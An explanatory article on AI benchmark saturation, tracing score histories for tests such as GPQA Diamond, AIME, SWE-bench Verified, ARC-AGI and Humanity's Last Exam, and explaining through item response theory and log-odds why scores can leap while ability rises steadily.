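# Benchmark saturation and the jump in reasoning-model scores since 2024

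## What benchmarks, saturation and reasoning models are

Researchers compare AI language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Through 2023 and most of 2024, even the leading models did badly on the hardest benchmarks in mathematics and science. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Within about a year, models of the same type had high scores on many of those benchmarks. Observers disagree about how large and sudden the change was, what caused it, and how much it matters outside the tests. Much of the disagreement stems from how a benchmark converts a model's answers into a score.

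### How a benchmark works

Many arguments about AI progress cite GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts wrote the questions at graduate level, with four options each, and other experts reviewed them. A much easier question in the same format would be: "A chemist mixes equal volumes of 0.10 M acetic acid (pKa 4.76) and 0.05 M sodium hydroxide. What is the pH? (A) 2.9 (B) 4.8 (C) 7.0 (D) 8.7." The answer is B, because the base neutralises half of the acid, which makes the pH equal to the pKa.

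The tester puts the question into a prompt template (typically an instruction to think step by step and finish with a letter), sends it to the model, and uses a short program to find the letter in the reply. B, the correct answer, earns a point and anything else earns nothing. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, and random guessing gets about 25%. In programming benchmarks, automatic checks run the code that the model wrote. When answers are free text, a second language model often marks them.

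Even in the simple case, scores can vary with the test setup. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many of these tests itself, compares the popular software packages for GPQA Diamond and finds that they use different instructions and randomness settings. When Epoch tried several such settings on one OpenAI model, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. That range is within the noise. For a model with a true success rate of 77%, the standard error on 198 questions is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points, so a two-point lead on GPQA Diamond means very little. Developers do not seem to be inflating their results on this test, since most of their published GPQA scores agreed closely with Epoch AI's own runs.

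Other choices, such as the number of attempts, change the score much more. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 models, reports o1's results on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. The model scored 74% with one answer per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000. Another common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem one time in five and its attempts are independent, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. That figure is not comparable to another model's single-attempt score.

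Tools also affect scores, especially on tests where the model has to act and not just answer. The software that gives a model its tools and returns the results is called a scaffold. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs to fix, changing only the scaffold shifts the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave recent models far larger token budgets than testers normally allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9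 points on average. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, though this result comes from only 12 problems and has a margin of error of 11 points either way. The extra tokens added only about 0.3 points on a medical benchmark and on one of two software benchmarks. The larger gains are somewhat overstated because a run counted as solved if any of the model's submissions was right, even if the model had no way of knowing which one.

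Reasoning models use more inference compute than their predecessors by design, so charts that compare the two usually reflect different compute budgets as well as different models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched compute budgets over a wide range, but few published score charts do this.

### Where saturation begins

Saturation is the point at which leading models score so near the top of a benchmark that their scores no longer distinguish them. The highest score a benchmark allows in practice, its ceiling, is often below 100% because some questions are faulty and some answer keys are wrong. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found documented quality problems in 40, though these included much more than wrong answers. They note that some of the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified reject code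 that works.

There is no agreed threshold for saturation. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, count a benchmark as saturated once any model has reached 80%, and 27 of the 52 benchmarks they examined met that threshold. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the same figure to new tests, treating a benchmark as already obsolete if the best model scores 80% on the day of launch. The rule is easy to use, but 80% is just a round number. If errors in a test limit the achievable score to 83%, a model at 80% has nearly reached the maximum, whereas on a test without errors it could still gain 20 percentage points.

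Akhtar and colleagues define a benchmark as saturated when the top models are both statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. They reject the habit of calling a test finished when models match human experts, partly because good human baselines are scarce and partly because models can still differ from each other well above the human level.

When GPQA Diamond became saturated depends on the definition. In September 2024, o1 scored just under 80%, beating the PhD-level experts OpenAI had recruited to take the test. That score saturated the benchmark by the human standard but not by the 80% rule. In Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch, dates its real saturation to the winter of 2025, more than a year later.

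The statistical definition also has arbitrary parts. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap and call the result R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. They class 0.7 and above as high, and 29 of their 60 benchmarks qualify. But to stop a few enormous test sets from dominating, they calculate the noise as if a test of n questions had only √n. If the best model scores 94% on a 198-question test and the fifth-best scores 91%, the index is 0.91 (which they call very high) using √198, or about 14, questions, but 0.28 (which they call low) using all 198. When they tested how much this choice matters, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories.

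The index also measures only how closely scores bunch together, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. Models can bunch together far below the real ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contains possible examples from tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, where scores run from 60% to 90% and as little as 3 points separate the top 15 models. So it is probably a coincidence that two studies with different rules and different lists of tests both arrive at about half.

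Developers also drop old tests from their reports. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no published result for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a long-standing exam in 57 subjects, or on the mathematics test MATH-500. Saturation is the likely reason, but a company may also leave out a test because of its cost or because the result is unflattering, so the end of reported scores is only weak evidence that a test is saturated.

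### From chat models to reasoning models

A 2023 chat model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of text and then adjust it, largely with human ratings, so that its replies suit users. It starts replying to a question immediately and spends roughly the same computation on each token whether the question is easy or hard. If the opening words commit it to a wrong answer, the rest of the reply tends to support that answer.

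By 2022, users had found that adding "think step by step" to a question led the model to write out some working and improved its answers. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison describes o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. Chat models could also show their working, so the line between them and reasoning models is less sharp than the marketing suggests.

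A reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Much of this training uses problems whose answers a program can check, and it reinforces the chains that lead to correct answers. According to OpenAI, o1 learned in this way to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was failing. Its accuracy on the AIME rose with more of this training and with more computation while answering.

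The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review that Yoshua Bengio chaired with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses a riddle to show how models with and without reasoning differ. The answer must be something "dark as night in the morning light" that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answers "a sugar cube" and then forces each line to fit, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model first works through the lines, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. Its reasons for rejecting the pencil and the candle are rather muddled, but it considered alternatives before answering. Bengio and colleagues adapted the example from real replies to illustrate the mechanism, not to measure performance. They add that reasoning models can also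 produce irrelevant or circular chains of reasoning.

Other models followed o1-preview quickly. OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024 and announced its successor, o3, the same month, but did not release o3 until April 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, which showed that companies other than OpenAI could use the method. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. A year later Bengio and colleagues described reasoning systems as mainstream, and reasoning has been standard in the leading models since.

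### Scores, ability and usefulness

The question "Did AI jump in late 2024?" can be about scores, ability or usefulness. Commentators often answer it for one of these with evidence about another.

The question about scores is the easiest to answer. It requires results on the same benchmark over time, with some care to account for differences in attempts, tools and inference compute.

Nobody can observe ability directly, so statisticians infer it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Epoch AI treats a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of a model's ability, flat near 0% and near 100% and steep in between. On that view, a steady rise in ability can produce a sudden jump in the score as models pass through the steep part. At the flat ends, the score barely distinguishes one model from another. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* points out, a very good model and an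 extremely good one both get 100%. Evidence about ability therefore comes from indices that link many benchmarks and from measurements with no fixed top score, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete.

Scores can also rise with little change in general ability, through contamination or targeting. Contamination means that test questions or their answers are in a model's training data, so the model may reproduce answers from memory instead of solving the problems. Targeting means training a model on the kind of task a benchmark contains, but not on its actual questions. This can teach a real skill, but a narrower one than the benchmark's name suggests. Fresh, altered and hidden questions help separate these effects from a broader gain, but they work better against contamination than against targeting. Burnham points out in Epoch AI's discussion that a laboratory might happen to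 buy training tasks that closely resemble a hidden benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, which is consistent with this concern, but their study included only four private benchmarks.

No test of self-contained questions can establish whether a model is useful. OpenAI cautioned that beating PhDs on GPQA Diamond did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds benchmarks at Epoch, says in the same Epoch discussion that in 2020 he would have expected a model that scored 50% on GPQA to have far larger economic effects than the world saw. He suspects that long, messy real tasks are inherently hard to capture in a benchmark. Burnham puts more of the blame on readers. He argues that a high GPQA score supports the conclusion that a model can answer other self-contained science questions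 of that difficulty, and that people should never have expected it to predict economic effects. He also thinks those effects have been large, and cites the sums that investors and customers now spend on AI.

Resolving their dispute requires different evidence, from studies that measure the time, quality and cost of real work done by people and firms. Such studies could show a jump even where ability has risen steadily. A model that completes nine-tenths of a job may save its user little time if finding the missing tenth takes as long as doing the work. A modest further improvement can then make it worth handing over the whole job.

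## Score histories: which tests were saturated, and how fast

The table below summarises the score histories of nine benchmarks, meaning the best results on each over time. People cite eight of them to argue that AI jumped in late 2024. The ninth, MMLU, was close to saturation before reasoning models existed. The starting score is the best one before September 2024 or, for MMLU and tests released later, the best around release. The gap is the time from that score to the first one above 80%. The 80% threshold is arbitrary, but it is the same for all nine tests.

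| Test | What it asks | Released | Starting score | First above 80% | Gap | Later high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | September 2020 | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | 86.4% (GPT-4, March 2023) | 2½ years | 91.8% (o1, December 2024) |
| AIME (mock papers) | High-school competition mathematics | Yearly exam | 10% (Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024) | 84% (o3, April 2025) | 9 months | 91% (GPT-5, August 2025) |
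| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice science | November 2023 | About 59% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024) | About 88% (o3, December 2024) | 6 months | Above 90% (late 2025) |
| FrontierMath | Very hard original mathematics problems | November 2024 | 2% (Gemini 1.5 Pro, November 2024) | None by August 2025 | – | 27% (GPT-5, August 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Working out the rule behind a few coloured grids | November 2019 | Over 40% (purpose-built systems, mid-2024) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | About 6 months | 98.5% (five models, November 2026) |
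| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder grid puzzles of the same kind | March 2025 | Under 5% (March 2025) | About 85% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | 11 months | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games by playing them | March 2026 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, autumn 2026) | About 6 months | 100% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | August 2024 | 45.2% (Gru agent, August 2024) | 80.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | 15 months | 97.0% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
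| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many disciplines | January 2025 | 8% (January 2025) | None by November 2026 | 22 months so far | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

The last entries for AIME, GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath are from 2025, so the current records are probably higher. Five of the eight newer tests went from their starting score to above 80% in under a year, while MMLU took two and a half years. But a test's starting score and its later score often come from different testers, tools and compute budgets, which makes a large difference for some tests.

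### Mathematics and science

The most consistent series is for mathematics. Epoch AI has scores for dozens of models on one set of mock AIME papers, and dates each score by the model's release. In March 2023 GPT-4 got 1% of these problems right, although it got 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. By July 2024 the best score had risen only to 10%. In September the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, scored 31% and 47%. The full o1 reached 73% in December, and o3 reached 84% the following April.

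Chat models also improved on the same papers. Less than two weeks after o1-preview came out, an updated Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 23%. GPT-4.5 scored 38% in February 2025, and xAI's Grok 3 scored 56% in April. Some of that progress may come from reasoning models, since developers can train a chat model on worked solutions that a reasoning model has written. Still, o3 was 74 points ahead of the best model of July 2024 and only 28 points ahead of Grok 3, which came out in the same month as o3.

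OpenAI reported scores of 9% for GPT-4o and 74% for o1 on the real 2024 exam, close to Epoch AI's 6% and 73% on the mock papers. However, o1 was also nearly six times as expensive as GPT-4o and 30 times slower, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the previous year's edition of the Stanford survey.

On GPQA Diamond, scores reported by the models' developers rose from 59% to 88%. Correcting for lucky guesses makes the rise larger, from roughly 45% to 84%. The AI Index reports a larger gain of 48.9 points for 2024 as a whole because it starts from the best score at the end of 2023. About 20 of those points came from ordinary chat models before September 2024. Over the same year, the best score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, rose by only 18.8 points.

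FrontierMath scores rose quickly and fairly evenly in Epoch AI's results, but by OpenAI's figure for o3, nearly all of the rise would have come within one month. When the test came out in November 2024, its makers hoped it would stay hard for years. No model solved more than 2% of the problems, and o1-preview solved 1%, so the first reasoning model had no visible advantage. A month later OpenAI announced 25.2% for o3. Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April and measured 10%. The difference could come from the compute setting, the choice of problems or changes to the model before release. In Epoch AI's results, the record went from 2% to 9% with o1 in December 2024, 19% with o4-mini in April 2025 and 27% with GPT-5 in August.

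MMLU scores were already too high for a large jump when reasoning models arrived. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, traces them from 43.9% with GPT-3 to 88.7% with GPT-4o in May 2024, and o1 added only 3 points. Benchmarks also saturated quickly before reasoning models existed. Google's BERT scored 80.5% on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, in October 2018, about six months after GLUE came out, although GLUE's first scores were already far above 10%.

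### Software repair

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is a real bug report from one of 12 Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to edit the code to fix it. The tester then runs two sets of checks that the model has not seen. One set failed before the developers fixed the bug and should now pass. The other set passed both before and after that fix and should still pass, which catches edits that break something else.

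The AI Index reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified went from 4.4% at the end of 2023 to 71.7% with o3 a year later. That comparison looks suspect, because SWE-bench Verified did not exist in 2023. OpenAI and the original SWE-bench team released it in August 2024, after software developers had screened the original's problems for unclear instructions and unfair checks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the screened problems, about twice the 16% it solved of the original ones.

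The 4.4% does appear to be a score on SWE-bench Verified, though. *UTBoost* (2025) reproduces a Verified leaderboard from 15 December 2024 that lists Anthropic's Claude 2 at 4.40%. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reported 1.96% for Claude 2, the best model it tested, on the original 2,294 problems.

The change was in the scaffold. The Claude 2 entry used a simple one that retrieves relevant files and prompts the model for a fix. By late 2024 the leading entries were agents, which can search the code, run it and try again. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 2.8% with retrieval and 22.4% with an agent on the same leaderboard. If the AI Index had started from the 22.4% score, which pairs a 2023 model with a 2024 agent, the gain would have been about 49 points instead of 67.

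Scores on this test were also climbing before reasoning models could have had much effect. An agent from the company Gru reached 45.2% in August 2024. Late that year, Anthropic wrote that no model had passed 50%. By 15 December, five systems had passed that mark, and at least two of them ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model.

The date on which models passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified depends on who ran the test. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* records Anthropic's own figure of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The testing company Vals AI gives nearly every model the same minimal scaffold, with a command line as its only tool. Its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard lists Opus 4.5 at 76.4%, and the first Claude model above 80% there is Opus 4.7, from April 2026, five months after Opus 4.5. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5 was also higher than Vals AI's, at 74.9% against 69.0%.

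Even one tester's scores may not be comparable over time. SWE-bench warns that scores from versions 1 and 2 of this minimal scaffold are not necessarily comparable. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI labels the test flawed and notes a major scaffold upgrade in February 2026.

Vals AI also breaks the results down by how long each task would take a human developer. GPT-5 (August 2025) solved 84% of the tasks that take under 15 minutes and 26% of the 42 tasks that take one to four hours. Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) solved 98% of the shorter tasks and 90% of the longer ones. Most of the late gains therefore came on the longer tasks. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models because it is saturated.

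Kaliaperumal fits a trend to 14 scores from October 2024 to July 2026, some reported by developers and others independent. The trend is fitted to the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 50% is odds of 1 and 90% is odds of 9. The odds grew 5.8-fold a year on average, and the trend line accounts for 78% of the variation in the log-odds.

A single growth rate hides the fact that progress was fastest in 2026, long after the first reasoning models. From October 2024 to November 2025, the best scores in Kaliaperumal's table rose from 49.0% to 76.8%, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by 3.4 in 13 months. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, on Vals AI's scaffold, the odds rose tenfold in eight months. Odds exaggerate differences near the top, where solving ten more tasks out of 500 takes a model from 95% to 97% and its odds from 19 to 32,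 but this effect is too small to explain the difference in pace.

### ARC-AGI and its resets

ARC-AGI is a series of three puzzle tests, and the best score has dropped to almost zero with each new version. The first, by the researcher François Chollet, shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for the grid that completes a new pair by the same rule. It went unsaturated for five years. GPT-4o on its own scored about 5%, but by the middle of 2024 purpose-built systems had passed 40%, including one that used GPT-4o to write and test thousands of candidate programs. In December 2024 o3 scored 87.5% at its most expensive setting. ARC Prize's *Results*, the leaderboard of the foundation that now runs the tests, lists five models from three companies at exactly 98.5%, which is probably the ceiling.

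ARC-AGI-2 kept ARC-AGI-1's format but made the puzzles harder, and it was saturated after 11 months. ARC-AGI-3 then replaced the static grids with 135 game-like environments in which the model has to discover the goal by acting, with human performance set at 100%. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that a few weeks after the benchmark's release in March 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Kaliaperumal reports that in July GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 then raised it to 30.2%.

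Whether GPT-6 Astra scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the scaffold used in the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. With a scaffold that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, Astra scored 99.9% at a lower effort setting, for $19,000.

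ARC-AGI-1 took five years from release to become saturated, ARC-AGI-2 took 11 months, and ARC-AGI-3 took about half a year. Some of this difference probably reflects faster progress, but the large laboratories also paid little attention to ARC-AGI-1 for most of its history and were ready for its successors when they were released.

The resets also separate models that the older versions cannot. ARC Prize has ARC-AGI-3 scores for nine models that it listed between 7 October and 20 November 2026. Four scored above 97% and the other five scored below 6%. One of those five, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, would have seemed close to the leaders from its scores of 96.5% on the first version and 81.7% on the second, but it scored 2.55% on the third.

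### Humanity's Last Exam and the effect of tools

Humanity's Last Exam has been slower to saturate. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and reported a best score of 8%. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, but that model had access to tools.

Anthropic's results for earlier models show roughly how much tools contribute. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* that summarises the test conditions. The tools included web search and code execution, and the model could use up to 3 million tokens. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model check every transcript for looked-up answers. Tools raised the scores of three later models by 4 to 7 points, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by the software company Vellum. If tools help Fable 5.2 about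 as much, it would score between 66% and 70% without them, and tools would account for at most an eighth of the 66-point rise.

Refusals also make scores harder to compare. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes an independent test in which Claude Fable 5 scored 53%, below the 57.8% that Anthropic reported without tools. The model refused to answer 9% of the questions. If the testers counted those refusals as wrong, it got 58% of the questions it answered right, which agrees with Anthropic's result.

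### A wider sample of tests

These nine tests are famous, and models may saturate famous tests faster because developers work harder on them. Deveci and Ataman collected a wider sample of 52 benchmarks from the published results of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, up to August 2025. No model had reached 80% on 25 of them. Of those 25, 15 dated from 2025, eight dated from 2024, and two were older tests of video understanding. Most of the tests on which a model had reached 80% covered mathematics, general knowledge, reading or common sense. Models took longer to reach that score on tests of programming and of skills such as tool use.

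By Deveci and Ataman's own count, ten of the 25 unsolved benchmarks dated from before 2025, so their conclusion that models had passed nearly all the benchmarks from before that year is too strong. Developers also drop saturated tests and adopt new ones because current models fail them, so most unsolved tests would be new at any date, even if progress had been slow and steady.

### Cause, breadth and pace

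The timing of a rise in scores is weak evidence about its cause. Scores on the mock AIME papers first rose sharply on the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but o1-preview differed from GPT-4o in computation per answer and probably in training data, as well as in reasoning training. On SWE-bench Verified, better scaffolds and a better chat model raised the record above 50% with little contribution from reasoning models. Only experiments that change one of these factors at a time can separate their effects.

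A few score histories cannot establish how broad the change was, because people tend to pick them after the scores have risen. BigCodeBench, a programming test that requires calls to many software libraries, gets much less attention. In results that the AI Index reproduces, o1 at its highest reasoning setting scored 35.5% on the test's hard set, and GPT-4 Turbo, a chat model from April 2024, scored 32.1%. The difference was about 3 points, although o1 had multiplied the AIME record by seven.

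How quickly ability improved is even harder to tell from these tables. Kaliaperumal argues that benchmarks now stop being useful sooner, and gives lifespans of about two years for GLUE, four for MMLU and two for SWE-bench Verified. Those three figures do not show a trend. Percentage points are no better for measuring speed. Between July 2024 and August 2025, Epoch AI's record rose by 81 points on the mock AIME papers but by only 26 on FrontierMath, although both test mathematics.

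## Measurement theory: why a test score can leap while ability rises steadily

The same improvement in a model can raise its score by many percentage points on one test and by few on another. Designers of exams for people met this problem long before AI and developed item response theory to deal with it. The theory gives the probability that a person with a given ability will answer a given question correctly. Researchers now apply it to language models.

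### Ability, difficulty and the S-curve

The usual version has one formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty share a scale, and a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The question's discrimination, a, sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model one unit below it 27%. With a = 3, those chances are 95% and 5%. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) credits Rasch (1960) with the simplest form, in which every question has the same discrimination, and Lord (1980) with the form that gives each question its own.

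A program estimates the abilities and difficulties from a table of which models answered which questions correctly, by searching for the values that make those results most likely. It can then estimate a new model's ability by finding the value that best explains that model's right and wrong answers, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does. Plain accuracy counts every question equally, whereas this estimate gives more weight to questions that better separate stronger models from weaker ones.

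Suppose ability rises by 1 a year, from 1 to 7, and a = 1 for every question. The table shows the scores on two tests.

| Year | Ability | Every question has difficulty 4 | Half have difficulty 1, half 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 1 | 2 | 12% | 37% |
| 2 | 3 | 27% | 45% |
| 3 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 73% | 55% |
| 5 | 6 | 88% | 63% |
| 6 | 7 | 95% | 75% |

Between years 2 and 4, the score rises by 46 points on the first test and 10 points on the second. A newspaper might report a breakthrough from the first result and stalled progress from the second, even though the models are the same and their ability rises steadily. The gains differ only because the first test's questions are closer together in difficulty. Sharper questions would make the leap larger. With a = 2, the score on the first test would rise from 12% to 88% in those two years.

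Epoch AI applies the same curve to whole benchmarks to link many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each benchmark has its own slope, which reflects how much its questions vary in difficulty. A single curve through the first and last scores of the second test above would have a slope of only 0.37. Epoch AI warns that several benchmarks saturating in quick succession may be misleading evidence of a speed-up, because ordinary scores do not measure the tests' slopes or relative difficulty.

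The formula is a simplification, and real questions differ in their discrimination, a. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits the formula to eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as correct, and finds that discrimination varies about tenfold within each. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) finds that the discriminations of the same questions hardly agree across languages, with an average rank correlation of about 0.10 on MMLU. How sharply a question separates models therefore seems to depend largely on its wording. A single ability number also cannot represent a model that is good at one kind of question and bad at another, so the LSIRM study also places models and questions on a map, where a model does better on the questions near it.

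Whether ability rises steadily depends on the formula. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets them by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A researcher could also stretch one end of the scale and change the shape of the curve to match. The new version would fit the answers equally well, but ability would no longer rise by the same amount each year.

### The ends of the scale

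Percentage points are especially misleading near 0% and 100%. A common remedy is to convert scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the log-odds, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 because it halves the number of errors. If all the questions on a test have the same difficulty and discrimination, the log-odds of the score rise in a straight line with ability.

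Converting scores to log-odds removes much of the contrast between the two mathematics tests in Epoch AI's score histories. Up to August 2025, scores rose by 81 points on the mock AIME papers and 26 points on FrontierMath, which are gains of 4.5 and 3.6 in log-odds. But near 0% or 100%, a few answers can change the log-odds considerably. If the FrontierMath record had started at 2% instead of about 1%, its gain would be only 2.9.

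Converting a score to log-odds also fails to recover ability when the questions vary in difficulty. In the second test above, ability rises by 6 but the log-odds of the score rise by only 2.2.

Wrong answer keys cause a different problem at the top of the scale. If 8% of the keys are wrong, a model that always gives the right answer scores about 92%. On the first test above, the scores in the last two years would then be 81% and 88% instead of 88% and 95%. Anyone who converted these scores to log-odds without knowing about the errors would see a gain of 0.5 instead of the true gain of 1, and might conclude that progress had slowed by half. Impossible tasks have the same effect. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses a version of AgentBench OS, a test of command-line work, after its maintainers had removed six of the 125 tasks as ill-posed. If no model could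 have passed those six, the highest possible score on the original version was 95%.

Multiple-choice tests also have a floor, the score from random guessing. When the floor and ceiling are known, correcting for them is simple. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides the result by the difference between the ceiling and the guessing rate. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 92%, a raw score of 88% becomes 94%. However, the ceiling is usually unknown until someone has rechecked the questions. METR, a research group, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, and its measurements run into the same kind of limit once models succeed at nearly everything in its task suite.

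### Questions chosen because models fail them

Test-makers often keep a question only if current models get it wrong. Phan and colleagues did this for Humanity's Last Exam, rejecting submitted questions that leading models could already answer. This filter is sensible, because a new test might otherwise be half-saturated on release, but it also makes the initial scores low.

The formula shows how large the effect can be. If half the questions in a pool have difficulty 1 and half have difficulty 7, a current model with ability 4 gets 50% of them right. The test-maker discards those questions and keeps the rest, about 95% of which have difficulty 7. The model's score on the new test is 0% by definition, but it would score about 9% if run again, because it failed some of the questions by bad luck the first time. Six years later, a model with ability 10 scores 95% on the new test. On the unfiltered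 pool, the score would have risen from 50% to 98% over the same period. The filter nearly doubles the rise, from 48 points to 86, largely by bunching the difficulties together.

A score of 2% or 8% at release is therefore weak evidence of how much models knew about a subject. It may also be unfair to the models the test-maker used to filter questions, since another model of equal ability will have different weak spots. Low starting scores also make a benchmark's difficulty harder to estimate. Epoch AI thinks its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high, because few models have done well on them yet and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

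### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden leaps before reasoning models existed, though they were comparing models of different sizes rather than different dates. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extending the trend from the small ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

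This example is weaker than it looks because the last step covers a 13-fold increase in size and the first only a doubling. In log-odds, the score rose by about 1.9 per doubling between 1% and 8%, and by about 1.0 per doubling between 8% and 80%. Improvement per doubling was, if anything, slower during the supposed leap, although the 1% score is too imprecise to be sure.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule produces most sudden leaps in test scores. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. For a 20-token answer, the chance of getting every token right is 1% when p is 80%, 12% when p is 90%, and 82% when p is 99%. Over the same range, the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily, from 4 to 2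 to 0.2.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether scoring methods could explain sudden leaps in ability, using arithmetic problems and OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of by exact match, the leap became a smooth rise. With exact match and many more test problems, the small models scored slightly better than chance instead of zero. The paper also reviewed the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the claims relied on one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. It did not claim that real emergence was impossible, only that the published examples might be a product of the analysis.

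Wei replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that all-or-nothing scoring often measures what users want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is not much use. Berti and colleagues make a similar objection to counting wrong tokens. If the correct sum is 9724 and the model writes 2724, only one token is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. These objections are fair, but they concern the leap's importance rather than its cause. A model may suddenly become useful to a user even though its error rate has fallen smoothly.

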